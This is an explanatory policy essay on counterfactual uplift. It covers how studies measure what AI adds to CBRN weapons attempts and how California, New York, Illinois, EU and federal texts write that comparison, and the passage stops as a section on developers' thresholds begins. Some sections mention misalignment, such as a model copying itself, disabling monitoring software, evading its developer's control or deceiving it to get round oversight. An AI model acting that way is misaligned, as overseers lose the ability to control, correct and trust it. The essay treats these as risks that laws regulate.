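# Counterfactual uplift as a legal measure of AI weapons risk, and why misalignment has no equivalent

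## What counterfactual uplift measures

Counterfactual uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than a similar person could do without it. Governments and AI companies use the idea mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where the fear is that a chatbot could help somebody with little training to build one. "Counterfactual" refers to the hypothetical case in which the same attempt is made without the model.

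Regulators need a comparison of this kind because much dangerous knowledge is already public. Suppose a chatbot explains, on request, how a harmful bacterium grows, and any university library holds a textbook with the same explanation. What has the chatbot added? Perhaps nothing, if the person asking would have found the book that afternoon. Perhaps a good deal, if that person would have opened the wrong book, misread the right one, or given up after a first failed attempt. The chatbot's answer is word for word the same in both cases, so nobody can tell them apart by reading it. (California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most capable AI models, handles the library case with an exclusion for public information.) What separates the cases is how people fare with the model and without it:

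uplift = outcome with the model − outcome without the model

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes measuring uplift as a shift from asking whether a model ever produces dangerous content to asking whether it increases the harm its users can do. But the term is not used consistently. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) defines uplift as the degree to which a model outperforms another information tool, such as a search engine, on a set of tasks. This definition compares two tools and leaves out the user. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has sometimes used the word for the improvement from one model version to the next. The word also suggests a gain, although the measured difference can be zero or negative.

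### The three choices

The formula gives no number until somebody has decided whom to compare with whom, which harm to score, and how large a difference counts.

The result of an uplift study depends partly on the skill of the people tested. A model that greatly helps a first-year student may be useless to a microbiologist. The result also depends on the baseline, meaning the tools available to the control group, which works without the model. The baseline is most often internet search. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners who run such studies, and the baselines they used ranged from basic search to other software and help from human experts. One interviewee remarked that a control group always has some technology, and gave the example of programmers, who had autocomplete before they had the AI assistant Copilot, so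 any gain from Copilot is a gain over autocomplete. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that search engines now have AI built in, so a group with "internet only" may be getting AI help.

The result can depend on the baseline. If 2% of people succeed with search, 4% with last year's model and 5% with the new one, the new model raises the success rate by three percentage points over search but only one over last year's model. A developer who compares each release only with its predecessor will see a series of small increases, however large the total increase over search becomes. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this the "boiling frog" problem.

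The harm is harder to measure, because researchers can't let participants build a weapon and count the results. Studies instead score a stand-in, such as a laboratory step or a written plan. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), experts graded attack plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, but nobody carried the plans out. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, notes that information alone may not be enough for someone who lacks a laboratory and materials. Uplift on the stand-in can therefore overstate uplift in the harm itself. It can also understate that uplift if the study left out the route to a weapon on which the model helps most.

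According to the same brief, every company threshold it reviewed, as of May 2025, called for "significant," "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the companies still had to judge how large a difference those words required. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for a complete claim. Filled in with invented details, it would read roughly like this: among adults with one college biology course, a week's access to the model instead of internet search alone raised the share who completed the task from 2% to 5%, with a stated margin of error, and any wider conclusion needs further evidence.

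### A worked example

Suppose 2 out of every 100 people with internet search succeed at a task that stands in for a step towards a weapon, and 5 out of every 100 succeed with the model. The absolute uplift is the difference between the two rates, 5 − 2 = 3 percentage points. The relative uplift is their ratio, 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5.

Now let one rule say that a model is dangerous if it at least doubles the success rate, and another that it is dangerous if it adds at least five points. The model is over the line under the doubling rule and under the line by the five-point rule, on identical data. Other pairs of rates come out differently:

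| Success without the model | Success with it | Difference | Ratio | Doubles? | Adds five points? | Extra successes per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 3 points | 2.5 | yes | no | 3,000 |
| 0.002% | 0.005% | 0.003 points | 2.5 | yes | no | 3 |
| 40% | 50% | 10 points | 1.25 | no | yes | 10,000 |

The ratio is the same in the first two rows, although one model produces a thousand times as many extra successes as the other. The model in the last row adds more successes than either of them but does not meet the doubling rule. No model can meet a doubling rule once the baseline rate is above 50%, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

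American courts have long faced the same difficulty. Kaye and Stern (2025), in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence written for US judges, note that parties in jury discrimination cases commonly subtract one percentage from another, while the federal employment agency uses a ratio. The agency generally treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Subtraction makes any gap between two small rates look small. If a college admits 5% of men and 1% of women, the gap is only four points, but a woman has a fifth of a man's chance of admission. Ratios, however, depend on whether one counts successes or failures. If the success rate rises from 2% to 5%, it grows by a factor of 2.5, but the failure rate falls from 98% to 95%, a ratio of 0.97, which makes the same change look negligible.

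Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units and so allows comparison between tasks scored in different ways. This seems to overrate the ratio, which depends heavily on how hard the task was to begin with. A regulator who wants to know how many more attacks to expect needs the two rates and some idea of the number of attempts. The difference between the rates is not enough alone either, because three extra successes in 100,000 attempts would matter very much if each killed thousands of people.

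The ratio also can't be calculated when nobody in the comparison group succeeds, because that would mean dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an infinite ratio and use it to flag a new capability, where the model enables a person to do something they could not do at all without it. But zero successes in a study do not establish that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is 2% and the comparison group has 50 people, there is a 36% chance that none of them succeeds.

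### Trials and chance

The most reliable source for the two rates is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign who gets the model. If people chose for themselves, those who picked the model might be keener or more skilled, and their results would reflect that as well as the model's effect. Random assignment makes the two groups likely to be alike in everything except access to the model, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the model, within the limits of chance.

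To test for statistical significance, a researcher assumes that the model made no difference and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as big as the one observed. That probability is the p-value, and by convention a result is significant if its p-value is below 5%. Kaye and Stern stress that the p-value is not the probability that the model made no difference.

Statistical significance depends on the number of people as well as the size of the effect. With 100 people in each group, 2 successes against 5 is an uplift of three percentage points, but the p-value is about 0.44, which is little evidence of a real effect. With 1,000 in each group, 20 successes against 50 is the same uplift, but if there were no real effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting this uplift, a trial would need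 nearly 600 people per group. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 people in total. For the rates in the second row of the table, a trial would need around 600,000 people per group. A trial that large is impractical, which is one more reason why researchers score easier steps.

A finding of "no significant uplift" may therefore mean only that the study was small. Specialists disagree about which standard to use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends requiring a p-value below 0.005 before anyone claims a new effect, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a dangerous model. They would keep the 5% significance level, recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern (a ratio of 5,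 in their example), and require positive evidence that any effect is small before a developer calls a model safe. Gupta and colleagues require both significance at 5% and a gain of at least a tenth of the scoring scale. On a scale of 0 to 100%, the three-point gain above would fail the size requirement too.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the report of a pilot study at Los Alamos, rejects formal testing for such studies. It argues that they should describe how an AI system changes what people do, since nobody currently needs a single yes or no from them. Such descriptions are worth having, but a rule that attaches a duty to a threshold does need a yes or no. For that purpose, the position of Vaccaro and colleagues is more persuasive, because a missed weapon does more harm than a false alarm.

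### Causation in law

Lawyers make a similar comparison for single events. Under the but-for test, an act is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 employment discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court described the test as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An event can have several but-for causes. If a crash would not have happened unless one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal, each mistake is a but-for cause. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's help could be a but-for cause of an attack even though the attacker also needed a laboratory. The test does not specify what should replace the thing removed, whether a search engine, a rival chatbot or nothing, so courts also face the problem of choosing a baseline.

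English courts also recognise a looser standard, material contribution, chiefly where several causes add up to one injury. A worker who breathed harmful dust from two sources, only one of them the employer's fault, may recover damages if the faulty source contributed more than a trivial amount, even without proof that the worker would otherwise have stayed healthy. Counterfactual uplift uses the but-for standard and applies it to groups. The two standards give different results when a capable attacker gets most of a plan from a chatbot but would have managed without it. The chatbot contributed materially but was not a but-for cause, so the uplift for that attacker is zero.

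The doubling rule has a legal counterpart. In the worked example, 2 of every 5 people who succeed with the model would have succeeded anyway, so the other 3, or 60%, succeeded because of the model. This assumes that the model never spoils an attempt that would otherwise have worked. In general the share is 1 − 1/ratio, which passes 50% when the ratio passes 2. A 2001 textbook quoted on Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, equates that point with "more likely than not", the ordinary standard of proof in civil cases. But the share only addresses what caused a harm that has already happened. It doesn't measure how likely the harm was, and would still be 60% if the success rates were 0.002% without the model and 0.005% with it.

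### Uplift and capability

A model's raw capability is what it can do by itself, such as answering expert questions correctly. Uplift is how much it adds to what a user can do, and either can be high while the other is low. A model that can reproduce everything in a library adds little for people who can use the library, while one with mediocre scores may add a lot for a beginner who needs an explanation of why an experiment failed. Ackerman and colleagues criticize existing biological benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, for measuring almost exclusively whether answers are correct. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, experts judged a good part of the model's instruction to be of expert quality in all four weapon domains, but the study found material uplift only in the radiological one.

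To distinguish the two, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model on the same task. If people with the model succeed 5% of the time and the model alone also succeeds 5% of the time, the users may have only passed on its output. If the model alone succeeds only 1% of the time, the 5% result depends on what the users contributed.

### Misuse and misalignment

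Everything so far concerns misuse, in which a person intends harm and an AI model helps to bring it about. The same kind of person can attempt the same harm without the model, and uplift is the difference between their success with it and their success without it. In misalignment, a model pursues aims or takes actions that neither its developer nor its user intended, for instance by copying itself to another computer or disabling the software that monitors it. The extreme case is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably monitor, correct or stop the system. In these cases the harmful act starts with the model, so there may be no would-be wrongdoer whose success with and without it could be compared. Lawmakers and companies have begun to regulate both dangers, often in the same documents. Can counterfactual uplift, or any comparison like it, measure misalignment, and if not, what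 could a law use instead?

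## How statutes and government guidance write the comparison

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risk from the most capable AI models. All three compare what a model provides with what people could find without AI, though none uses the word "uplift" or the phrase "internet search", or requires developers to run a trial with a control group. They do so through a public-information exclusion, a clause that removes a risk from the law's definition if it comes from information already available elsewhere. A 2023 US executive order and the European Union's code of practice instead refer to a model "lowering" a barrier, which implies a comparison with how high the barrier was before.

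### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on September 29, 2025, covers "frontier" models, meaning those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and most of those duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model, or its use or release of the model, will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

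- provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Nothing in this list compares the model with anything else. "Expert-level" is an absolute standard for the quality of the help, and a model could meet it while helping an expert who gained nothing from it. Gupta and colleagues found such a gap between expert-quality instruction and material uplift. "Materially contribute" doesn't require a comparison either, if courts read it like the material contribution standard in injury cases, which is looser than the but-for test.

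The exclusions that follow contain the comparison. A risk is not catastrophic if it comes from information the model outputs that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. For the chatbot that explains how a harmful bacterium grows, a developer would compare its answer with explanations in textbooks, journals and websites. If a library book holds much the same text, the law does not cover the risk from that answer.

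This procedure compares two pieces of information, whereas counterfactual uplift compares two groups of people, and the results can differ. Suppose 2% of novices succeed at some step with internet search and 5% succeed with the model, because the model finds the right passage in an obscure doctoral thesis. The uplift is three percentage points, but the thesis is public, so on a strict reading the exclusion applies and the risk doesn't count. Conversely, a model might diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph. No publication contains that answer, so the exclusion doesn't apply, even if a trial found that people did no better with the model than without it.

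On a looser reading, the exclusion covers bare information but not guidance. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers written shortly before the final vote, gives this reading some support. The committee's staff wrote that a search engine might direct somebody to information about the deadliest pathogens, whereas a frontier model can synthesize that information and guide the user through making a new one. On this view, the thesis and the model's tailored advice are not in "substantially similar form". The statute's wording permits either reading, but the looser one seems better suited to the law's purpose, because the law would otherwise exempt a model for putting scattered public facts into a usable order, which is much of what a novice lacks.

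The phrase "other than a foundation model" has a clearer effect, which is to stop a developer from escaping the definition by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. Without it, the first company to release a dangerous capability would have made that capability exempt for everyone else. The phrase leaves some awkward cases. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and those summaries presumably don't count as a public source, although the pages beneath them do. It's also unclear whether the source of a chatbot's answer posted on a website is the website or the chatbot.

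The exclusion also has no cutoff date. If a journal publishes a dangerous method next year, a model that explains the method moves out of the definition on the day of publication, while the number of people able to use the method goes up. This is consistent with measuring what AI adds, but the law covers less as more hazardous material becomes public. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to parts of the law each year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, the department must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the exclusion.

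### Who sets the threshold

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion set how large a harm must be, but the statute leaves developers to decide how much a model must add to the chance of that harm. Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", its own rules for managing catastrophic risk, that describes how it defines and assesses the thresholds for deciding whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The developer can therefore choose the baseline, such as internet search or the tools of some earlier year, and how large a difference to require.

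The law requires a developer to comply with its own framework, summarize its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million. A company that publishes a lax threshold and keeps to it breaks no rule about thresholds. Earlier in 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection adopted amendments that would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded one of their capability thresholds and what they did in response. The final text instead requires the more general summary of assessments and results.

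Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a case for this restraint in a letter of support reprinted in California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the Assembly's floor debate. Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed, and it contrasted disclosure with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. The Legislature also found that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice, though some developers followed it better than others.

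### The clauses on autonomous conduct and loss of control

The public-information exclusion has no practical effect on the law's other two categories, which cover a model carrying out a cyberattack without supervision and a model escaping its developer's control. These are actions, not information that could already be public.

Developers must also report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury:

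- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury (weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves);
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

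Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has been harmed. According to the same committee analysis, lawmakers narrowed certain incident categories from earlier drafts to those that "actually result in harm", as one of several concessions to the bill's opponents. Neither the control clause nor the deception clause requires comparing the event with what would have happened without the model.

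Large developers must also assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must send the state a summary every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. These provisions require companies to assess and report on loss of control, using whatever definition each company adopts.

### The 2023 executive order and "marginal risk"

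President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 included a comparison two years before SB 53 did. The order required companies to report to the government about "dual-use foundation models". One of its examples of what made a model dual-use was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who might design, synthesize, acquire or use CBRN weapons. The order set the threshold with the word "substantially" but didn't name a baseline. Lowering a barrier implies one, presumably the difficulty that non-experts faced before they had the model.

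The order's examples also included a model that could evade human control through deception or obfuscation. That example contained no comparison, and the same pattern later appeared in SB 53. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In early 2024 academic researchers gave the comparison a name and a method. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, were concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Several studies had reported that such models would answer dangerous questions. Kapoor and colleagues objected that this didn't show how much the models added, and proposed that anyone claiming a risk should work through six steps:

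1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to what steps 2 and 3 describe.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" found that existing research was too thin to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. For biological weapons, evidence was missing mainly from the second and fourth steps of the paper's framework, which cover the risk that already exists without open models and the risk they add. Studies had shown what a model would tell a user, but not what the user could have learned from the internet.

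The executive order had instructed the Commerce Department to report on open-weight models, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. NTIA adopted the marginal-risk argument and weighed the risks and benefits that open weights add beyond those of closed models and other existing technology. It found insufficient evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act.

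That conclusion depended heavily on the choice of baseline. If the baseline includes closed AI models, the marginal risk of an open model shrinks whenever a capable closed model comes out, even though the total risk from AI has risen. That may be the right comparison for deciding whether to restrict open weights in particular, which was the department's question, but it would be a poor one for deciding whether AI models as a whole are dangerous. A marginal test also favours release when evidence is scarce, because under it a critic who can't show added risk has not shown a reason to intervene.

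### SB 1047

While federal officials were working on open weights, California's legislature was debating SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener introduced both bills. SB 1047's drafters tried two ways of writing the comparison.

The June 5 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "hazardous capability" as a model's ability to help cause certain harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Covered models were those above limits on computing power and cost. The harms included mass casualties from CBRN weapons and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Of these American bills, this one came closest to defining counterfactual uplift. It compared people with the model to people without it and set a threshold, though a vague one. The baseline was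 everything except a covered model, so it included search engines and smaller AI systems.

The drafters applied the same test to damage from a model acting autonomously in a way that would be criminal if a human did it. The test fits this case badly because, if no person is trying to cause the harm, it is hard to say for whom causing it would be "more difficult" without the model.

The definition didn't last. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, summarizes an amended bill built around "critical harm". The summary lists neither the "more difficult" test nor an exclusion for public information. The version the California Legislature sent to the governor that September did exclude from critical harm any harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than covered models.

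According to the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, this exclusion meant that the bill covered only marginal risks, "not bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable". The summary also predicts that judges would often apply a but-for test to a separate clause, which excluded harms that the developer's work had not "caused or materially enabled". That prediction is plausible for "caused" but less so for "materially enabled", which a court could apply to a large contribution even if the harm would have happened without it.

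SB 53's exclusion covers publicly accessible information without specifying who must be able to access it, whereas SB 1047's referred to an "ordinary person". In a LessWrong discussion, *My takes on SB 1047*, one participant described publicly accessible information as exempt, and another replied that a developer could still be liable if an ordinary person could not have obtained it. A method described only in specialist literature might therefore have remained inside SB 1047's definition. SB 1047's wording is closer to uplift because it depends on what a particular kind of person can do, but SB 53's is easier to check. That may be why the drafters preferred it, though this is an inference.

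SB 1047 also counted smaller AI models as part of the baseline. It excluded information available from sources "other than a covered model", so an answer that anybody could get from a cheaper chatbot would have been exempt. The later SB 53 does not count any foundation model as a public source, which makes it stricter than SB 1047 on this point, though it is milder in most other ways.

The definition mattered more in SB 1047 than it does in SB 53. SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and would have let the Attorney General sue. A dispute over whether some information was public could therefore have decided whether a model was released, while under SB 53 it affects what a company assesses and publishes.

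Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the committee's 2025 analysis, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and applied regardless of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. He called for a solution informed by "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

### How the exclusion came into SB 53

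After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. The report came out in June 2025. Its lead authors included Bommasani, who had helped develop the marginal-risk argument the year before. The report advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk by asking whether AI models create risks beyond those that society already accepts from "prior technologies, such as risks from search engines".

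Kapoor and colleagues had asked what risk open-weight models add, and the Commerce Department had compared those models with both closed models and older technology. The working group changed the baseline again by asking what risk foundation models in general add beyond older technology. SB 53 does the same, since its exclusion leaves all foundation models out of the baseline.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the working group's question and presents the bill's definition of catastrophic risk as a response to it. According to the committee, each listed form of conduct would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed. This historical comparison helps explain why "expert-level" seemed a natural term, but the statute uses the term without referring to the past.

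The committee gives a second account of the exclusion, listing it among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The legislature's floor analysis includes it in the bill's recent amendments, along with smaller penalties and the removal of independent audits. The two accounts are compatible, because excluding public information follows from the working group's advice and also reduces developers' worries. It is less clear which opponent asked for the exclusion. In a joint letter, as reprinted in the floor analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complain about company-size limits, trade secrets, whistleblower rules and penalties.

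The committee's own evidence for weapons risk would not have passed the marginal-risk test. It cited a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students spent an hour using chatbots and identified four potential pandemic pathogens, methods of making them and DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. The committee reported no comparison with students who had only a search engine. It also cited a 2022 experiment in which an AI system for designing drugs, altered to reward toxicity, generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in six hours. Because that system was not a general-purpose chatbot, the result is weak evidence of what SB 53's frontier models would add. These examples may still have been reasonable grounds for requiring companies to investigate, but they don't establish how much uplift there was.

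### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began with different wording. The version that the State Senate first passed defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, "caused or materially enabled" by a large developer's work on a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. Law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

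Hochul signed the revision on March 27, 2026, bringing the law into line with California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and its public-information exclusion almost word for word. Like SB 53, it lets developers set the thresholds. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred, which is a shorter deadline than SB 53's. The changes take effect on January 1, 2027.

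Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with the General Assembly's *SB0315*, which contains the same exclusion. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states as using one regulatory template. A clause added late to California's bill, partly to satisfy its opponents, has therefore become the standard American form of the comparison.

Illinois requires developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California had dropped this requirement. An auditor could find that a company broke a promise to test its model against internet search. It is less clear that the auditor could object to an undemanding baseline if the company disclosed it and kept to it.

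### The EU Code of Practice and NIST's guidance

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out the details, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. The code's description of CBRN risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact they could have.

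The first half resembles the American executive order, except that the order referred to non-experts and the code refers to malicious actors of any skill. The second half covers a case that the order's wording missed. A trained chemist already faces a low barrier, but a model might help that chemist make a weapon that kills more people. This uplift would increase the harm from each success without changing the success rate.

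Neither half states a baseline or a number. Signatories must define their own measurable risk tiers, based on what a model can do, and justify the level they treat as acceptable. The code also lists loss of control as a separate systemic risk, which it describes as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That description does not compare anyone's performance with anyone else's.

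The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) came closest to telling companies to measure the difference a model makes. It published draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, in July 2024 and revised it in January 2025. The revision put more emphasis on marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to what a malicious actor could do with tools already available. Developers were to consider this so that they didn't treat every alarming answer as a new danger. The guidance is voluntary and sets no threshold.

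### Federal bills and pre-release review in 2026

Congress has not enacted a comparable law, but its members wrote several drafts in 2026. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it came days after President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

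*The Great American AI Act* (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026), a draft bill, introduces a new comparison, between a model's expected benefits and its catastrophic risk. Risk mitigation is acceptable if it is enough to ensure that the benefits outweigh the risk, given the probability and size of each. Uplift can affect only the risk side of this comparison, so a model with substantial uplift could be acceptable if its benefits were large enough, and a model with slight uplift could be unacceptable if it had little use. In a Q&A about the draft, the Office of Lori Trahan (2026) lists "CBRN uplift", without defining it, among the risks that independent assessors would examine, along with cybersecurity, biosecurity and loss of control.

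Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 23. It follows SB 53 closely but rewrites the weapons clause. It replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons to the list. This change moves the comparison from the exclusion into the main definition and removes the absolute standard. Under the bill, even modest help that is not publicly available could count if it materially contributed to a risk of harm on the required scale.

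The bill also keeps the old exclusion, which disregards information that is available only from foundation models, but the new main clause has no such limit. If three popular chatbots all offer the same help, a developer could argue that the help is "publicly available" and so outside the definition, an argument that SB 53's wording blocks. A court might use the exclusion to interpret the main clause, but it would be simpler for Congress to add the same limit to the main clause.

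The FRONTIER Act would give developers less discretion than the state laws do. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for their frameworks, and the largest companies would have to hire licensed verification organizations. To get a licence, an organization would have to submit its proposed benchmarks and methods. In practice, these organizations might choose the baseline. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. Renewal would require a new finding. If the Secretary used this power, whether a model stayed on the market could depend on the meaning of "not publicly available".

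The bill covers loss of control more broadly than the state laws do. It would make any loss of control of a frontier model a reportable incident, whether or not it injured anybody. The June draft also dropped the requirement of actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but it left out deception by the model, which the July bill restored. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records.

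Other proposals contain less of a comparison. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) defines a security risk partly by whether AI could "substantially facilitate" the development or deployment of a CBRN or offensive cyber weapon. That sets a degree of help without stating a baseline. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care normally means acting as a reasonable company would. Uplift could be evidence of what a reasonable company ought to have noticed, but the duty doesn't depend on it.

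Federal testing has used another baseline. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models for the government, published an evaluation comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models. That comparison shows which model performs better or is easier to misuse, but it can't show how either would change what a person with a search engine could do.

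The table shows what the main texts specify. Entries in the last column describe how much a model must add, not how large the resulting harm must be.

| Text | Compared with | Harm | How much the model must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | Non-experts' earlier difficulty, by implication | Designing, making, acquiring or using CBRN weapons | "Substantially" lower barrier |
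| SB 1047, June 2024 draft | People without a covered model | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | "Significantly more difficult" without it |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | What an ordinary person can get from other sources, including smaller AI models | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | No amount stated |
| SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws | Public sources other than foundation models | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Left to developers |
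| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Malicious actors' earlier position, by implication | CBRN attacks or accidents | "Significantly" lower barrier or greater impact |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 (proposed) | Publicly available assistance | As in SB 53 | Minimum requirements set by a federal official |

### Why drafters found the comparison usable

The comparison's main political advantage is that it answers a common objection to AI rules, that the dangerous material is already online. If a law covered all dangerous answers, a company could reasonably complain that it was being punished for repeating information from a library book. The exclusion avoids this objection by limiting the law to material that isn't already publicly available. The committee's list of concessions and the SB 1047 summary's remark about material that anyone could find with Google are direct evidence that this mattered in California.

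Lawyers also know how to work with this comparison. The SB 1047 summary uses but-for causation to explain one of that bill's limits, and courts have used the phrase "materially contribute" before. Even a judge with no experience of AI has probably had to decide whether an injury would have happened without a defendant's conduct. Similarity of form is also a familiar question, at least from copyright disputes. None of the drafters is on record as choosing SB 53's words for these reasons, so the influence of legal familiarity is an inference.

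It is also an inference that the drafters valued the comparison because researchers can test it. A trial can show whether people do better with a model than with search alone, whereas a phrase such as "dangerous capability" gives no obvious second condition to test. But the public-information exclusion, taken literally, requires a literature search rather than a trial. Someone has to find the nearest published equivalent of what the model produced and judge whether the two are alike. A skilled librarian and a weapons specialist could do that in a few days without any participants.

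To prove that an answer is already public, a developer has to identify where it appears, and a list of the best public sources on making a weapon would itself be hazardous. SB 53 allows companies to redact published documents for public safety, so they can keep such a list private, but outsiders then can't check the claim. Companies that run trials avoid some of this problem, because they can publish a success rate, which is less revealing than a list of sources. Under the state laws, a developer can use either kind of evidence, or neither, as long as it describes its method and follows it.

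## How AI developers set the baseline and the threshold

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave the thresholds to developers, so the working legal standard for uplift is often a company's own wording. Companies were writing such thresholds before any law required them to. Anthropic, for example, published its first safety framework in September 2023.

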